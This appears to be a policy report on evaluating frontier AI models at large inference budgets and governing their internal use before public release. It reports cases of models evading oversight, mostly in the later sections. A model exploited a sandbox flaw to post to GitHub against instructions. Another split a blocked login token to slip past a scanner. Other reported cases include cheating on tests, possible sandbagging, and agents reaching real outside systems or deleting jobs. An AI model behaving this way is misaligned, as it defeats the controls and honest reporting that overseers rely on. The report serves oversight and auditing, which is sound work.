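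METR (2026) notes that some tasks where errors have serious consequences and are hard to spot are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. Choosing a research direction is also hard to check. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR looked at such work in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). They asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If none of the designs is any good, using a larger inference budget to produce more of them mainly gives people more to read.

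### Measured curves

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, and the security company Irregular published curves in March 2026 showing how models' hacking performance changes with inference budget. Each used its own private tasks to test models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, each consisting of one step by the agent and its result. Both periodically condensed the session history so that the model could keep working after filling its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once.

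AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that the success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget. Each doubling added about the same number of percentage points, so each equal gain took twice as many extra tokens as the last. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones. The runs were still cheap, averaging about $10 and always costing less than $60, though a full evaluation needs many of them.

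AISI researchers then tried the same approach outside hacking. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), and added earlier AISI results from two hacking tests. Each model made five long attempts at every task under each of two conditions. In one, the model was told whether each answer it submitted was correct, and in the other, only that the answer had been saved. The model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, but the attempt ended if it kept repeating itself.

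To see whether a curve had levelled off, the researchers took the score at the token limit, subtracted the score at half the limit, and divided by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30. The result is the number of percentage points that a tenfold increase in tokens would add at the current rate. They called growth weak if this number was below one.

| Test | Usual budget, in tokens | Limit in the study | Average gain, in points | Still improving at the limit? |
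|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | One or two of six models |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | Mostly the newer models |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | All six |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | Some |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | None |
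| Short hacking tasks | Not compared | 50 million | Not compared | All ten |
| The Last Ones (attack on a simulated company network) | Not compared | 100 million | Not compared | Three of five |

The gains on the first two tests varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The gains on the software tests are small partly because evaluators already use large budgets for them, so the starting point is high. AISI's *More compute, more capability* starts from one million tokens instead of the top of the usual range, and reports a gain of about 25% on the same two software tests by ten million tokens. A claim that extra compute "adds little" is therefore incomplete without the starting budget.

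More computation does not always help. On HealthBench, all six models' scores had levelled off by the usual 16,000 tokens. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that the models may have lacked the necessary medical knowledge, or that the automated grader or their simple set-up could have limited the scores.

Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model learned whether it was right and 9.3 without that feedback. Even the lower figure is generous, because the model was scored on its best answer although it did not know which one that was. If a company cannot check the answers, scoring the last one submitted would often be a fairer measure.

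How an evaluator divides a budget also affects the result. With the same total number of tokens, ten short attempts beat one long attempt by 19 points on Humanity's Last Exam but by only about three on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro. On those two, short attempts helped only near the top of the budget range, where each attempt was long enough to make progress. Newer models gained less from splitting the budget, and three of them did worse on FrontierMath. An evaluator who only repeats short attempts may therefore underestimate the models that most need oversight.

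The inference budget makes the largest difference on long tasks. Evaluators often describe a model by its time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. At the 80% success rate AISI uses for its short hacking tasks, the best models' horizon was about two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. The estimated rate of progress over the previous year was also about 60% higher at the larger budget, so a regulator who relies on tests at a small, fixed budget can misjudge both how capable models are and how fast they are improving.

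When the token budget is small, models run out on the longest tasks first. AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model it tested finished with fewer than 30 million tokens. On MirrorCode, a test from the research group Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, one model used up to a billion tokens on work that would have taken an engineer weeks.

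More recent results come from Zero Energy, AISI's hardest network simulation, which has stronger defences than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run with their cyber safeguards switched off, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

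GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs. If AISI had stopped each run at $150, it would have recorded a failure in at least half of them.

### Choosing the largest budget

In July 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK, a proposed US standard for digital signatures meant to resist quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). A test limited to $60, the cost of AISI's most expensive run in the March study, would have stopped after 0.06% of that spending and almost certainly recorded that the model could not break HAWK.

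How far a test should exceed the company's planned inference budget depends on how success changes with budget. Success tends to rise with the logarithm of the budget, so testing at 20% above the planned budget would reveal almost nothing new. Testing at ten times the planned budget is more useful where the evaluator can afford it.

The test should also cover budgets that someone who stole the model could afford. Prices for ordinary use give a rough idea of the cost. The Decoder reports that a 100-million-token run on one of AISI's network simulations cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. A thousand runs at $85 each would cost $85,000, a small sum for a state. A criminal group might spend much less, so results at low budgets are also useful for showing which abilities people with little money could use.

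A result that is expensive to produce today may also be cheap to produce next year. At the median rate that Ruiloba Portilla found, a $100,000 attack would cost about $1,400 a year later, though that rate comes from general benchmarks and can't predict when a particular threat will become cheap. Even so, a company that dismisses a dangerous result because it cost too much should say when it will check the price again.

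Testing every task at the largest budget is too expensive. Suppose an evaluator makes five attempts at each of 71 short hacking tasks, the number in AISI's set. This would cost $3,550 at $10 an attempt, but $35.5 million at $100,000 an attempt, the price of the HAWK attack. The evaluator therefore has to run every task at a modest budget and choose a few for the largest one. The obvious candidates are tasks that the model sometimes solves or partly completes. AISI scores The Last Ones in 32 steps, so even a failed run shows how far the model got. However, the sample should also include important tasks on which the model has made no progress, since it might show no sign of solving a problem like HAWK in the first $1,000 of spending.

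Time can limit testing as much as money can. AISI's pre-release tests of GPT-6.2 Astra lasted only four days, according to Constantin, and a typical successful run took most of a day. METR (2026) had ten business days to test Claude Opus 5.5 on five kinds of task. Evaluators can run many attempts at once, but they cannot shorten a single 60-hour attempt, and a fault in the set-up may force them to start again. For an internal model, the company can remove the time limit by letting tests continue while the model stays in a restricted environment.

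### Estimating results beyond the tested budget

If success rises steadily with the logarithm of the budget, an evaluator can draw a straight line through the results at smaller budgets and extend it. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. The success rate rises by 25 percentage points while the budget grows by a factor of 25. Since log₁₀ 25 is about 1.40, the slope is 25 ÷ 1.40, or about 18 points for each tenfold increase. Extending the line to a billion tokens, another factor of 20, gives a success rate of about 53%.

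The uncertainty is large even if the line really is straight. If each of the two measurements came from 100 separate runs, sampling error alone would give the estimate at a billion tokens a 95% range of about 35% to 71%. A company and its regulator could reach opposite decisions if they relied on opposite ends of that range.

The line may also bend, as many of the curves that McFadyen and colleagues measured flattened when the budget grew. Other curves may stay near zero until a model has enough tokens to finish the task, as happened with The Last Ones. AISI still lists forecasting high-budget performance from lower-budget runs as an open question and is developing methods to do it.

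Evaluators can instead estimate how many tokens a task needs from how long it takes a person. Across 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, AISI found that token use rises with human time, with a fitted exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. If tokens grow as human time raised to that power, a task that takes 60 times as long should need between 18 and 60 times as many tokens. But AISI also says that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task and millions on an hour-long one, which is a much steeper rise. The relationship can help identify a budget that is obviously too small for a week-long task, but it is too loose to set a budget precisely.

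A better check is to hold out the results of the largest runs. The evaluator predicts the score at 50 million tokens from runs of up to 10 million, then compares the prediction with the actual score. If the prediction is off by ten points over a fivefold increase, a prediction over a hundredfold increase deserves little trust. An extrapolation that comes close to a capability threshold is a reason to run the larger test. It is not good evidence that the model is safe, because most of the ways an extrapolation can fail involve something the smaller runs could not show.

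### Tools, people and teams of agents

Elicitation should match the best set-up available to anyone who might use the model. For an internal model, that usually means the company's own tools, the version with the fewest safeguards, and access to the code and data that staff would give it. According to METR (2026), OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's unedited reasoning, and a guide to setting up the company's coding agent. Without that help, an evaluator might spend most of a short test getting the model to work properly.

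The HAWK result also came from a model working with a researcher. A fully automatic test might have missed the attack even with a $100,000 budget. Evaluators should therefore include some runs in which an expert can redirect the model, and record how many hours the expert worked and what they contributed.

Realistic tools make a test more dangerous. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a hacking evaluation in which agents had internet access because a real attacker would have it. In a few runs, the agents used it to act against real systems. AISI paused its highest-risk tests, restricted internet access and began monitoring runs as they happened. An evaluator who removes internet access for safety should record that choice, because the model may be more capable with access. Copies of websites and software inside the test environment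 can replace some of what the model loses.

Teams of agents are harder to measure. McFadyen and colleagues gave every model the same simple agent set-up and describe their results as a lower bound. They did not try more elaborate methods, such as a search that explores several lines of work and keeps the most promising ones. A company that runs hundreds of agents with a shared message board needs to test them in that arrangement, because agents that divide up a task can do things that the same number of separate attempts cannot. Agents can also interfere with one another, so a team may do worse than a single agent given the same total number of tokens.

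Comparisons should count the compute used by every agent in a team, including those that plan the work or check the answers. McFadyen and colleagues left the tokens used by automated judges out of their budgets, which is reasonable for a study of the models themselves. But when a company uses a second model to pick the best of a thousand attempts, the budget should include that model's tokens, because its selection is part of the system's ability.

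### When to stop

A test that finds a dangerous ability can stop early. Once a model has broken into a well-defended network several times, further runs may help to estimate the cost but will not change the conclusion. Gathering evidence that a model lacks the ability takes much more work. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether more compute still allows a model to solve new tasks. Until those budgets are defined, an evaluator can use McFadyen and colleagues' slope, which measures how many points a score gains per tenfold increase in tokens. If a score rises from 30% at 25 million tokens to 33% at 50 million, the slope is 3 points divided by 0.30 (the base-10 logarithm of 2), or about ten points, and the test has clearly stopped too soon.

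A flat curve is more convincing if the evaluator knows why the failed runs ended. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, at least 92% of the failed attempts ended because the model kept submitting much the same answer. On TerminalBench, more than a third ended because the model ran out of tokens. More tokens probably wouldn't have helped the runs that kept repeating an answer, at least with those tools, but might have helped the ones that ran out.

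Irregular suggests measuring cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. In the earlier example, it is $100 ÷ 0.002, or $50,000. As the budget for each attempt rises from very low, the cost per success should fall, because more attempts finish. Later it rises again, as extra tokens go to attempts that went wrong much earlier. The budget with the lowest cost per success is the cheapest way to use the model, which helps in judging what criminals could afford. But it is a poor place to end a safety test, because a state that badly wants one particular result will pay far more than the minimum.

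AISI has also released optstop, a program that continues a test while the results are uncertain and stops once they are precise or stable. This can save a lot of money on tasks that a model always passes. For rare successes, the evaluator should set the stopping rule in advance and require a minimum number of attempts, since a long run of failures can look stable even when the true success rate is 0.2%.

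### Weak elicitation, saturated tests and models that recognise a test

A large budget cannot make up for poor tools. If the agent software crashes after an hour, or loses its notes when the context window fills, the model's score stops rising as the budget grows, and the model looks weaker than it is. Outside evaluators may also not know about better methods the developer uses internally. METR says its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max relied on OpenAI's assurance that it had shared any known elicitation technique or internal tool that drastically improved performance. An auditor should ask for the same assurance in writing, then compare the test set-up with the one the company's researchers use.

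The way evaluators score rule-breaking can matter more than the budget. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had evaluated with its usual agent set-up, by exploiting faults in the test or using forbidden methods. When METR counted those attempts as failures, it estimated that the model could complete 11.3-hour tasks half the time. The estimate rose to 71 hours when METR excluded the attempts, and to more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures reliable. For an overseer of internal use, a run in which the model cheats should not count only as a failure, because it is also evidence of the model's skill and of how it may behave when it has access to real systems.

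Once every model passes a test, it no longer distinguishes between them, and a larger inference budget cannot raise a score of 100%. Hacking tests have reached this point quickly. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 scored close to 100% in AISI's evaluations, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on the public test ExploitBench, according to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the Zero Energy test, and OpenAI's models solved it the first time they tried.

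Evaluators can still learn from a saturated test by measuring how cheaply a model passes it. The median cost of solving Zero Energy fell by about 60% between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. But evaluators need harder tasks to find the upper limit of a model's ability. Irregular's FrontierCyber uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved and solved none in the hardest group. GPT-6 Astra also found previously unknown flaws in widely used products, so a test of this kind needs a plan for reporting them to the makers.

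AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that a new model can do everything the old one could, or that a low score on a few familiar tasks means the new model is weaker overall.

A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in real work. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment, and METR (2026) warns that capable models may moderate their performance. More attempts do not solve this, because if a model holds back every time, its measured success rate is zero however large the budget, even if it could succeed by trying. METR uses automated monitors to look for deliberate underperformance, but they can miss it.

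The developer of an internal model can also compare test results with what the model does in everyday use. If staff records show the model finding difficult software flaws that it failed to find in a test, the test result is wrong, whatever the cause. Evaluators should look for such conflicts before they accept a low score. Agreement between the test and the records is reassuring but does not prove that the model lacks the ability, since ordinary work may never require it.

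### What a test report should state about its budget

AISI recommends that evaluators publish their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time. McFadyen and colleagues add the rules for submitting answers, the feedback and the division of computation between attempts. For an internal model, a regulator or auditor needs at least the following:

- The exact version of the model, which safeguards were on, and the dates of the test.
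- The limit on each attempt in tokens, turns, hours and money, and whether the token count includes text the model read, its reasoning, and the work of other agents.
- The number of tasks, the number of attempts at each, and the total spent.
- The results at several budgets, with the range of uncertainty and the slope at the highest one. If nobody solved a task, the report should give the highest success rate that the failures leave open.
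- How many failed attempts ran out of budget, how many stopped for another reason, and what happened to attempts that broke the rules.
- The tools, data, internet access and expert help available, the number of agents, and whether they could communicate.
- Who or what decided that an answer was correct, and whether the model received that information during the attempt.
- The largest budget that anyone in the company has used or may use on one task, next to the largest budget tested. If the first is bigger, the report should give any estimate for the gap separately from the measured results, with the method behind it.

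## Deciding whether internal use may begin

No law now in force requires a developer to get permission before its staff start using a new model, so each company decides for itself. The most important step is moving the model out of the closed environment where researchers train and test it, after which it can work with the company's source code, staff messages and the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a company document of 18 November 2026, treats internal use as a separate stage. OpenAI describes the move to this stage as a major change in risk, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

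### What companies require now

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, published developers' answers to questions about internal use. OpenAI said outside testers finished only after the model was in broad use inside the company. Another developer said its outside testers finished before broad internal use began. A third said that by then it had completed only the tests for scheming, hacking and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances).

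The institute also asked how much safety testing broad internal use required. One company had no formal requirements, and another applied the same risk management as for a public release. OpenAI pointed to its existing safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, which requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the "Critical" level of capability. None of its models had reached that level.

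By August 2026 that answer was out of date. OpenAI disclosed preliminary evidence in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for hacking. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting its safety rules and had paused its largest planned training run.

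Under the November rules, a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. Each review covers both the model and its safeguards. 日本時事新聞 lists the main requirements for internal use:

- Tests of alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend) and of how easily staff can monitor it. Some look for particular failures, such as getting around security restrictions. Others replay records of work with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to see how the new model tends to behave.
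- Classifiers, which are filters that detect and block dangerous requests, against cyberattacks and biological weapons. Staff get the same configuration as customers.
- Monitoring of everything the model produces, with particular attention to attempts to send data out of the company.
- An automatic check that returns risky actions to the user, which OpenAI normally requires of staff who use Codex.

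OpenAI is less precise about who decides. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, may check decisions at each stage, and a board committee oversees them. Under the Preparedness Framework, the group only makes recommendations, which management can reject. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the Californian and European rules, covers internal use only "in some cases", for the risk that a model gets around oversight. But it requires a written justification for accepting a model's remaining risk, which an auditor should ask for first. The justification must include the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold.

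Anthropic also reviews models before internal use. Section 2.18 of its August 2026 Risk Report describes a much shorter process than the one before release, consisting mostly of discussions among the main people concerned, according to the commentator thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Most or all of the evidence comes from older checkpoints (versions of the model saved earlier in training). As an extra precaution, Anthropic first used Model 2, which it does not plan to release, only in parts of the company with better controls. thezvi welcomes the review but suggests that the main review should perhaps happen at this point, because wide internal use may be the greatest danger. Anthropic had just raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

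METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers twelve companies with published safety policies, including Google DeepMind. A general policy may not show what happens in the days before staff get a model, so an overseer should ask every developer for its written steps for giving staff access, the names of the people who approve them and the records of its last few decisions.

### Apollo Research's recommendations

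Apollo Research proposed a more complete system in April 2025. *AI Behind Closed Doors* recommends that companies:

1. Test for scheming before internal use, and show that they could control a model that schemed.
2. Give staff access in tiers, based on need and possibly on security clearance.
3. Create a board to supervise decisions about internal use, and a team to enforce them through monitoring and human review.
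4. Write a system card, an account of the model's abilities, tests and safeguards, before internal use begins, and share it with cleared staff and the relevant government agencies.
5. Prepare emergency plans with governments for threats that get past the other measures.

OpenAI's rules now include part of the first recommendation, and its advisory group and board committee do some of what the third recommends. Current practice is further from the fourth because OpenAI publishes its system cards at release.

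The first recommendation depends on tests that a capable model may recognise as tests, so a good result cannot justify removing the other controls. The third is weak because a company can overrule or replace a board it has appointed. Sending the system card to a government agency would help, because the agency would know about the model even if the company ignored its board.

### A full safety case or a short review

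A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and that safety cases can inform decisions about internal use. OpenAI wants structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. But its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls the full safety case an "aspirational north star", because new abilities make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

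The main advantage of a written case is that a reviewer can find its weakest point. Anthropic's August report is close to a safety case in form. Its argument about misalignment depends on several linked claims. The first is that the company's models probably lack strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm without revealing it in their reasoning or actions. The company accepts that many of the other claims would fail if this one were false. A reviewer with only an afternoon could start with that claim and ask how Anthropic tested it. If colleagues only talked the decision over, they might well never state the assumption.

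A long document can still be unconvincing. thezvi expected stronger arguments and finished the report slightly less confident that the risk was low. A full case also takes time to write, and engineers may retrain the model before the case is finished.

The length of the case should depend on what the model will be allowed to do. A study on an isolated machine needs perhaps two pages, covering how the researchers know the machine is isolated, who is watching the model and how to stop it. A model that will start training runs or grade its successor needs a full case.

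### A procedure in stages

The table gives one workable order for granting permissions. It combines Apollo Research's tiers with OpenAI's and Anthropic's practice, and adds the evidence required at each stage.

| Stage | What the model may do | Evidence due first | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Isolated research** | Work on copies of code for named researchers, with no outside connection | A test that the environment is closed; working monitoring and stop controls | Heads of research and security |
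| **Pilot** | Help a small group with real work; read selected code; propose changes that a person must approve | Capability tests above the planned inference budget; alignment tests; a live check of every safeguard | A senior executive outside the project; safety and security heads can each refuse |
| **General staff use** | Reach most code, staff messages and approved websites | The full record of the pilot, with no serious incident unresolved | The same people, with notice to the board committee |
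| **Critical work** | Change production code, start training runs, produce training data or direct other agents without approval of each action | A full safety case, a written dissent and an outside review | The same people and the board committee |

Helpful-only versions need separate approval at every stage, granted to named people for a limited time. In the Future of Life Institute's comparison, two developers already restricted such versions to staff who had applied for access to meet a research need.

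The evidence should concern the version that staff will use. If most of it comes from an older checkpoint, the company should list the changes since then and rerun a short, fixed set of tests on the final version. The first stage also needs evidence about running many agents together, because a container tested with one agent may not confine thousands. OpenAI combined 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow.

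The best published template for deciding who can refuse internal use comes from OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September 2026 for training runs, which 卜 describes in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. A colleague from another team writes a "dissent report", identifying flaws in the safety case and independently estimating the risk, and the training team must reply. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then read the case, and each of them can veto the run. The leader responsible for the run is accountable for the safety case, and safety counts in that person's performance review.

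These guidelines apply to training, and OpenAI has not published an equivalent veto over internal use. The same veto should cover both, since it would be odd if the head of safety could stop the company from training a model but not from giving the model access to the source code.

A reviewer should be able to refuse approval because evidence is missing, as the FDA can with a clinical hold, without having to prove that the model is dangerous. A reviewer with a veto may still never use it, because reviewers work for the company and know how much it wants the model. An auditor should ask how many decisions the reviewers have made, and how often they refused or added conditions. If they have reviewed twenty models and approved all of them without conditions, the auditor should read several of the cases closely.

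The changes listed earlier, such as new tools, wider permissions or larger budgets, should reopen the decision on internal use. So should a serious incident, a safeguard that turns out not to work, or any of the conditions the company wrote into its justification. OpenAI's training guidelines require a plan to pause every related run if somebody discovers a flaw that could invalidate the safety case. Under the same guidelines, a run pauses automatically if nobody answers a priority alert in time.

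After a serious incident during internal use, the model should return to the previous stage at once, and staff should need approval to restore its permissions. Approval should expire after a fixed period, perhaps three months, so that a model doesn't keep wide permissions just because nobody has reviewed it again.

### The cost to research

The main objection to these gates is that they slow research, including research on safety. People who study how a model deceives or breaks rules need the newest model before anyone relies on it. Companies also use their models as safeguards. Anthropic, for example, has Claude models read the records of other models' work and review changes to its code, so delaying the use of a better model can delay improvements in monitoring.

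Until developers agree on shared rules, a company that delays can also let rivals catch up. OpenAI cited this risk on 30 November 2026 when it proposed such rules. The proposal, summarised in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), would require developers to show that their safeguards are adequate at agreed thresholds, but OpenAI has not specified the first threshold or the evidence needed to pass it.

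Staged permissions address much of this objection. Safety researchers can start work on an isolated copy almost immediately, before the company decides on wider use. The pilot stage also produces evidence that no test could supply. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what happened when the company gave a few staff a model built to work alone for long periods.

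In one internal evaluation, the company told the model to post its results only to Slack, the staff messaging service, but the task's public instructions said to submit them to GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a flaw in its restricted environment and then posted the results to GitHub. Earlier models had given up instead. Another time, a scanner detected a login token and blocked the model, so the model split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them later.

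OpenAI's tests before internal use had missed this kind of behaviour. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, retrained the model and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of checking one action at a time. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

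This is good evidence for starting small, but a pilot without serious violations doesn't rule out many of them in general use. Suppose a model completes 1,000 pilot sessions without a serious violation. By the rule used earlier for failed attempts, the company can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 0.3%. With 100,000 sessions a week in general use, that rate would still allow up to 300 serious violations every week. A pilot can find common faults, but the company has to protect against rare ones by limiting what the model can damage.

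The objection still partly holds for research that needs wide access, such as a study of how thousands of agents behave with the company's real tools. That research will have to wait longer, but it is also the most likely to cause an accident.

### Safeguards that failed without anyone noticing

An approval does little good if the safeguards it describes are switched off. Anthropic disclosed two such failures in 2026, and in both it had believed for months that a protection was working.

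From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). A software setting meant only for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging, so the exchanges never reached reviewers.

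Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic concedes that many of those vendors could not have kept out even a less capable attacker. When Anthropic later had a Claude model read everything the contractors had written, the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them. All but 62 of the other 440 came from exercises in which people deliberately tested the model's limits. That is fairly reassuring for 133 million exchanges, but the review came after the exchanges had taken place and depended on what one model recognised as harmful.

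A simple test could have found the problem on the first day. Staff could have chosen a harmless prompt that the filter was designed to block, sent it through every route into the model, including the contractors' platform, and checked that the filter blocked it each time. Comparing daily counts would also have worked, because the platform handled about 400,000 exchanges a day on average and the filters would have recorded none of them. No single setting should be able to turn off both a safeguard and the record that it is off, and every exemption should have an owner and an expiry date.

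The second failure occurred in tests of hacking ability built by an outside partner. Anthropic says Claude was told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. One model uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which most Python software is installed, and 15 systems installed it.

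Finding these cases took three searches:

- The first covered about 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic thought the model could have reached the internet. It found three incidents, which the company disclosed on 30 July.
- In August, while collecting transcripts for METR's independent investigation, staff noticed a set that the first search had missed. It contained a fourth incident. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, notes that this one dated from January.
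- Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, or about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

Reading more transcripts is a poor way to discover that a cable is plugged in, because the four incidents involved only seven runs. A random check of 5% of all transcripts would have had about a 30% chance of including at least one of those runs (1 − 0.95⁷), and the reviewer would still have had to recognise the incident.

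The better check is to try to reach an outside address from inside the environment before every run, and to cancel the run if the connection succeeds. The developer should do this test itself, since in this case the partner's assurance was wrong. An alarm on outgoing traffic would catch a connection that opened later. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so even an hourly check could have interrupted them. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. It now sets requirements that partners must meet before running unreleased models without safeguards against hacking.

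Both failures happened outside ordinary staff use, one among contractors and the other during testing. The Hugging Face attack also began in a test. A company that checks its safeguards only just before staff receive a model will therefore check too late, so the table also lists the evidence needed at the isolated stage.

### What to ask about monitoring

An overseer can ask what a monitoring system leaves out without knowing how the system works. OpenAI says it monitors everything its frontier models produce in research and internal use. Anthropic's coverage is more uneven, according to thezvi's summary. For most staff, an automated monitor reads all of the model's extended reasoning from the most common agent tools, but the company samples other kinds of tool use at rates as low as 0.2%.

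One of the gaps led to an incident at Anthropic. An employee whose AI use was not monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agents it started could act without asking permission and without monitoring. Staff noticed only when the agent, apparently by accident, deleted other people's computing jobs. The company could have found this gap in advance by comparing the list of accounts that could reach those computers with the list of accounts under monitoring, so an overseer should ask for both lists.

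The next question is how long the company takes to stop a model after the first sign of a problem. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training used a fault in its environment to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and that a person began looking three minutes later, but that OpenAI did not stop the work for another 2.5 hours. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. Its central control can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and a detected internet connection stops the work automatically. In less obvious cases a person still has to give the order, so the company should report the time from first sign to final stop, not only how quickly the control works after an order.

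The last question is who reads the alerts. At Anthropic, researchers review about 50 agent sessions a week by hand, after automated filters have removed most false alarms. In two cases those filters also removed most of the genuine alerts. An overseer can ask the company to plant a few known violations each month and report how many reached a person. The overseer should also ask who on duty at night can stop a model without calling a manager, and when one of them last did.

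## Reporting on models the public has not seen

By the time a company's staff start using a new model, the company has test results, lists of permissions and monitoring records that nobody outside it has read. The three state laws require summaries but leave their contents largely to the company. Two papers from 2026 propose what to include. The guide by Delaney and colleagues, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), organises a report around the ways a model or an employee could do harm. A workshop paper by Charnock and colleagues, for the machine-learning conference ICML, organises a report around the facts a company should disclose.

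### An argument about risk and a list of facts

The IAPS guide considers two sources of danger, a model that misbehaves on its own and an insider who misuses or steals one. For each, the company gives evidence on three risk factors:

| | Means | Motive | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The model** | Scores on hard benchmarks; how much of the company's research it does; ability to hide its reasoning | Behaviour when it seems to be unwatched; cheating in training; misbehaviour that staff have noticed | Its tasks and permissions; what monitoring catches; results of attempts to beat the controls |
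| **An employee or contractor** | How much more help the model gives with weapons or hacking than public models do; whether it refuses harmful requests | Background checks; breaches of security rules; number of people flagged as a concern | Number of people at each level of access; logging; break-in tests |

Harm requires all three factors, so strong evidence against any one of them would be reassuring. The guide calls for evidence on all three because any one piece may be wrong.

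The arguments also weaken at different rates. "The model cannot do this" is the most likely to fail as models improve. "The model would be caught" holds up best if the company keeps attacking its own controls. Delaney and colleagues expect motive to eventually matter most, because a very capable model with wide access will have both the means and the opportunity. But motive is hard to measure, since models sometimes behave well only when tested. An overseer should find out which factor a company's conclusion rests on. Anthropic's August argument, that its models lack covert abilities, is about means, so the company should already be planning a replacement.

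Under the guide, a company has to show that internal use adds no meaningful risk beyond that of AI systems already on the market. This comparison keeps the report focused on what is new, but it weakens the standard if a careless competitor releases something dangerous. It also works poorly for some harms, because public chatbots have no comparable opportunity to sabotage a developer's training code. Reports should therefore give the total risk as well as the added risk, as Anthropic's August report does.

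Charnock and colleagues divide their list into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. If a company will not answer everything, they would start with four questions:

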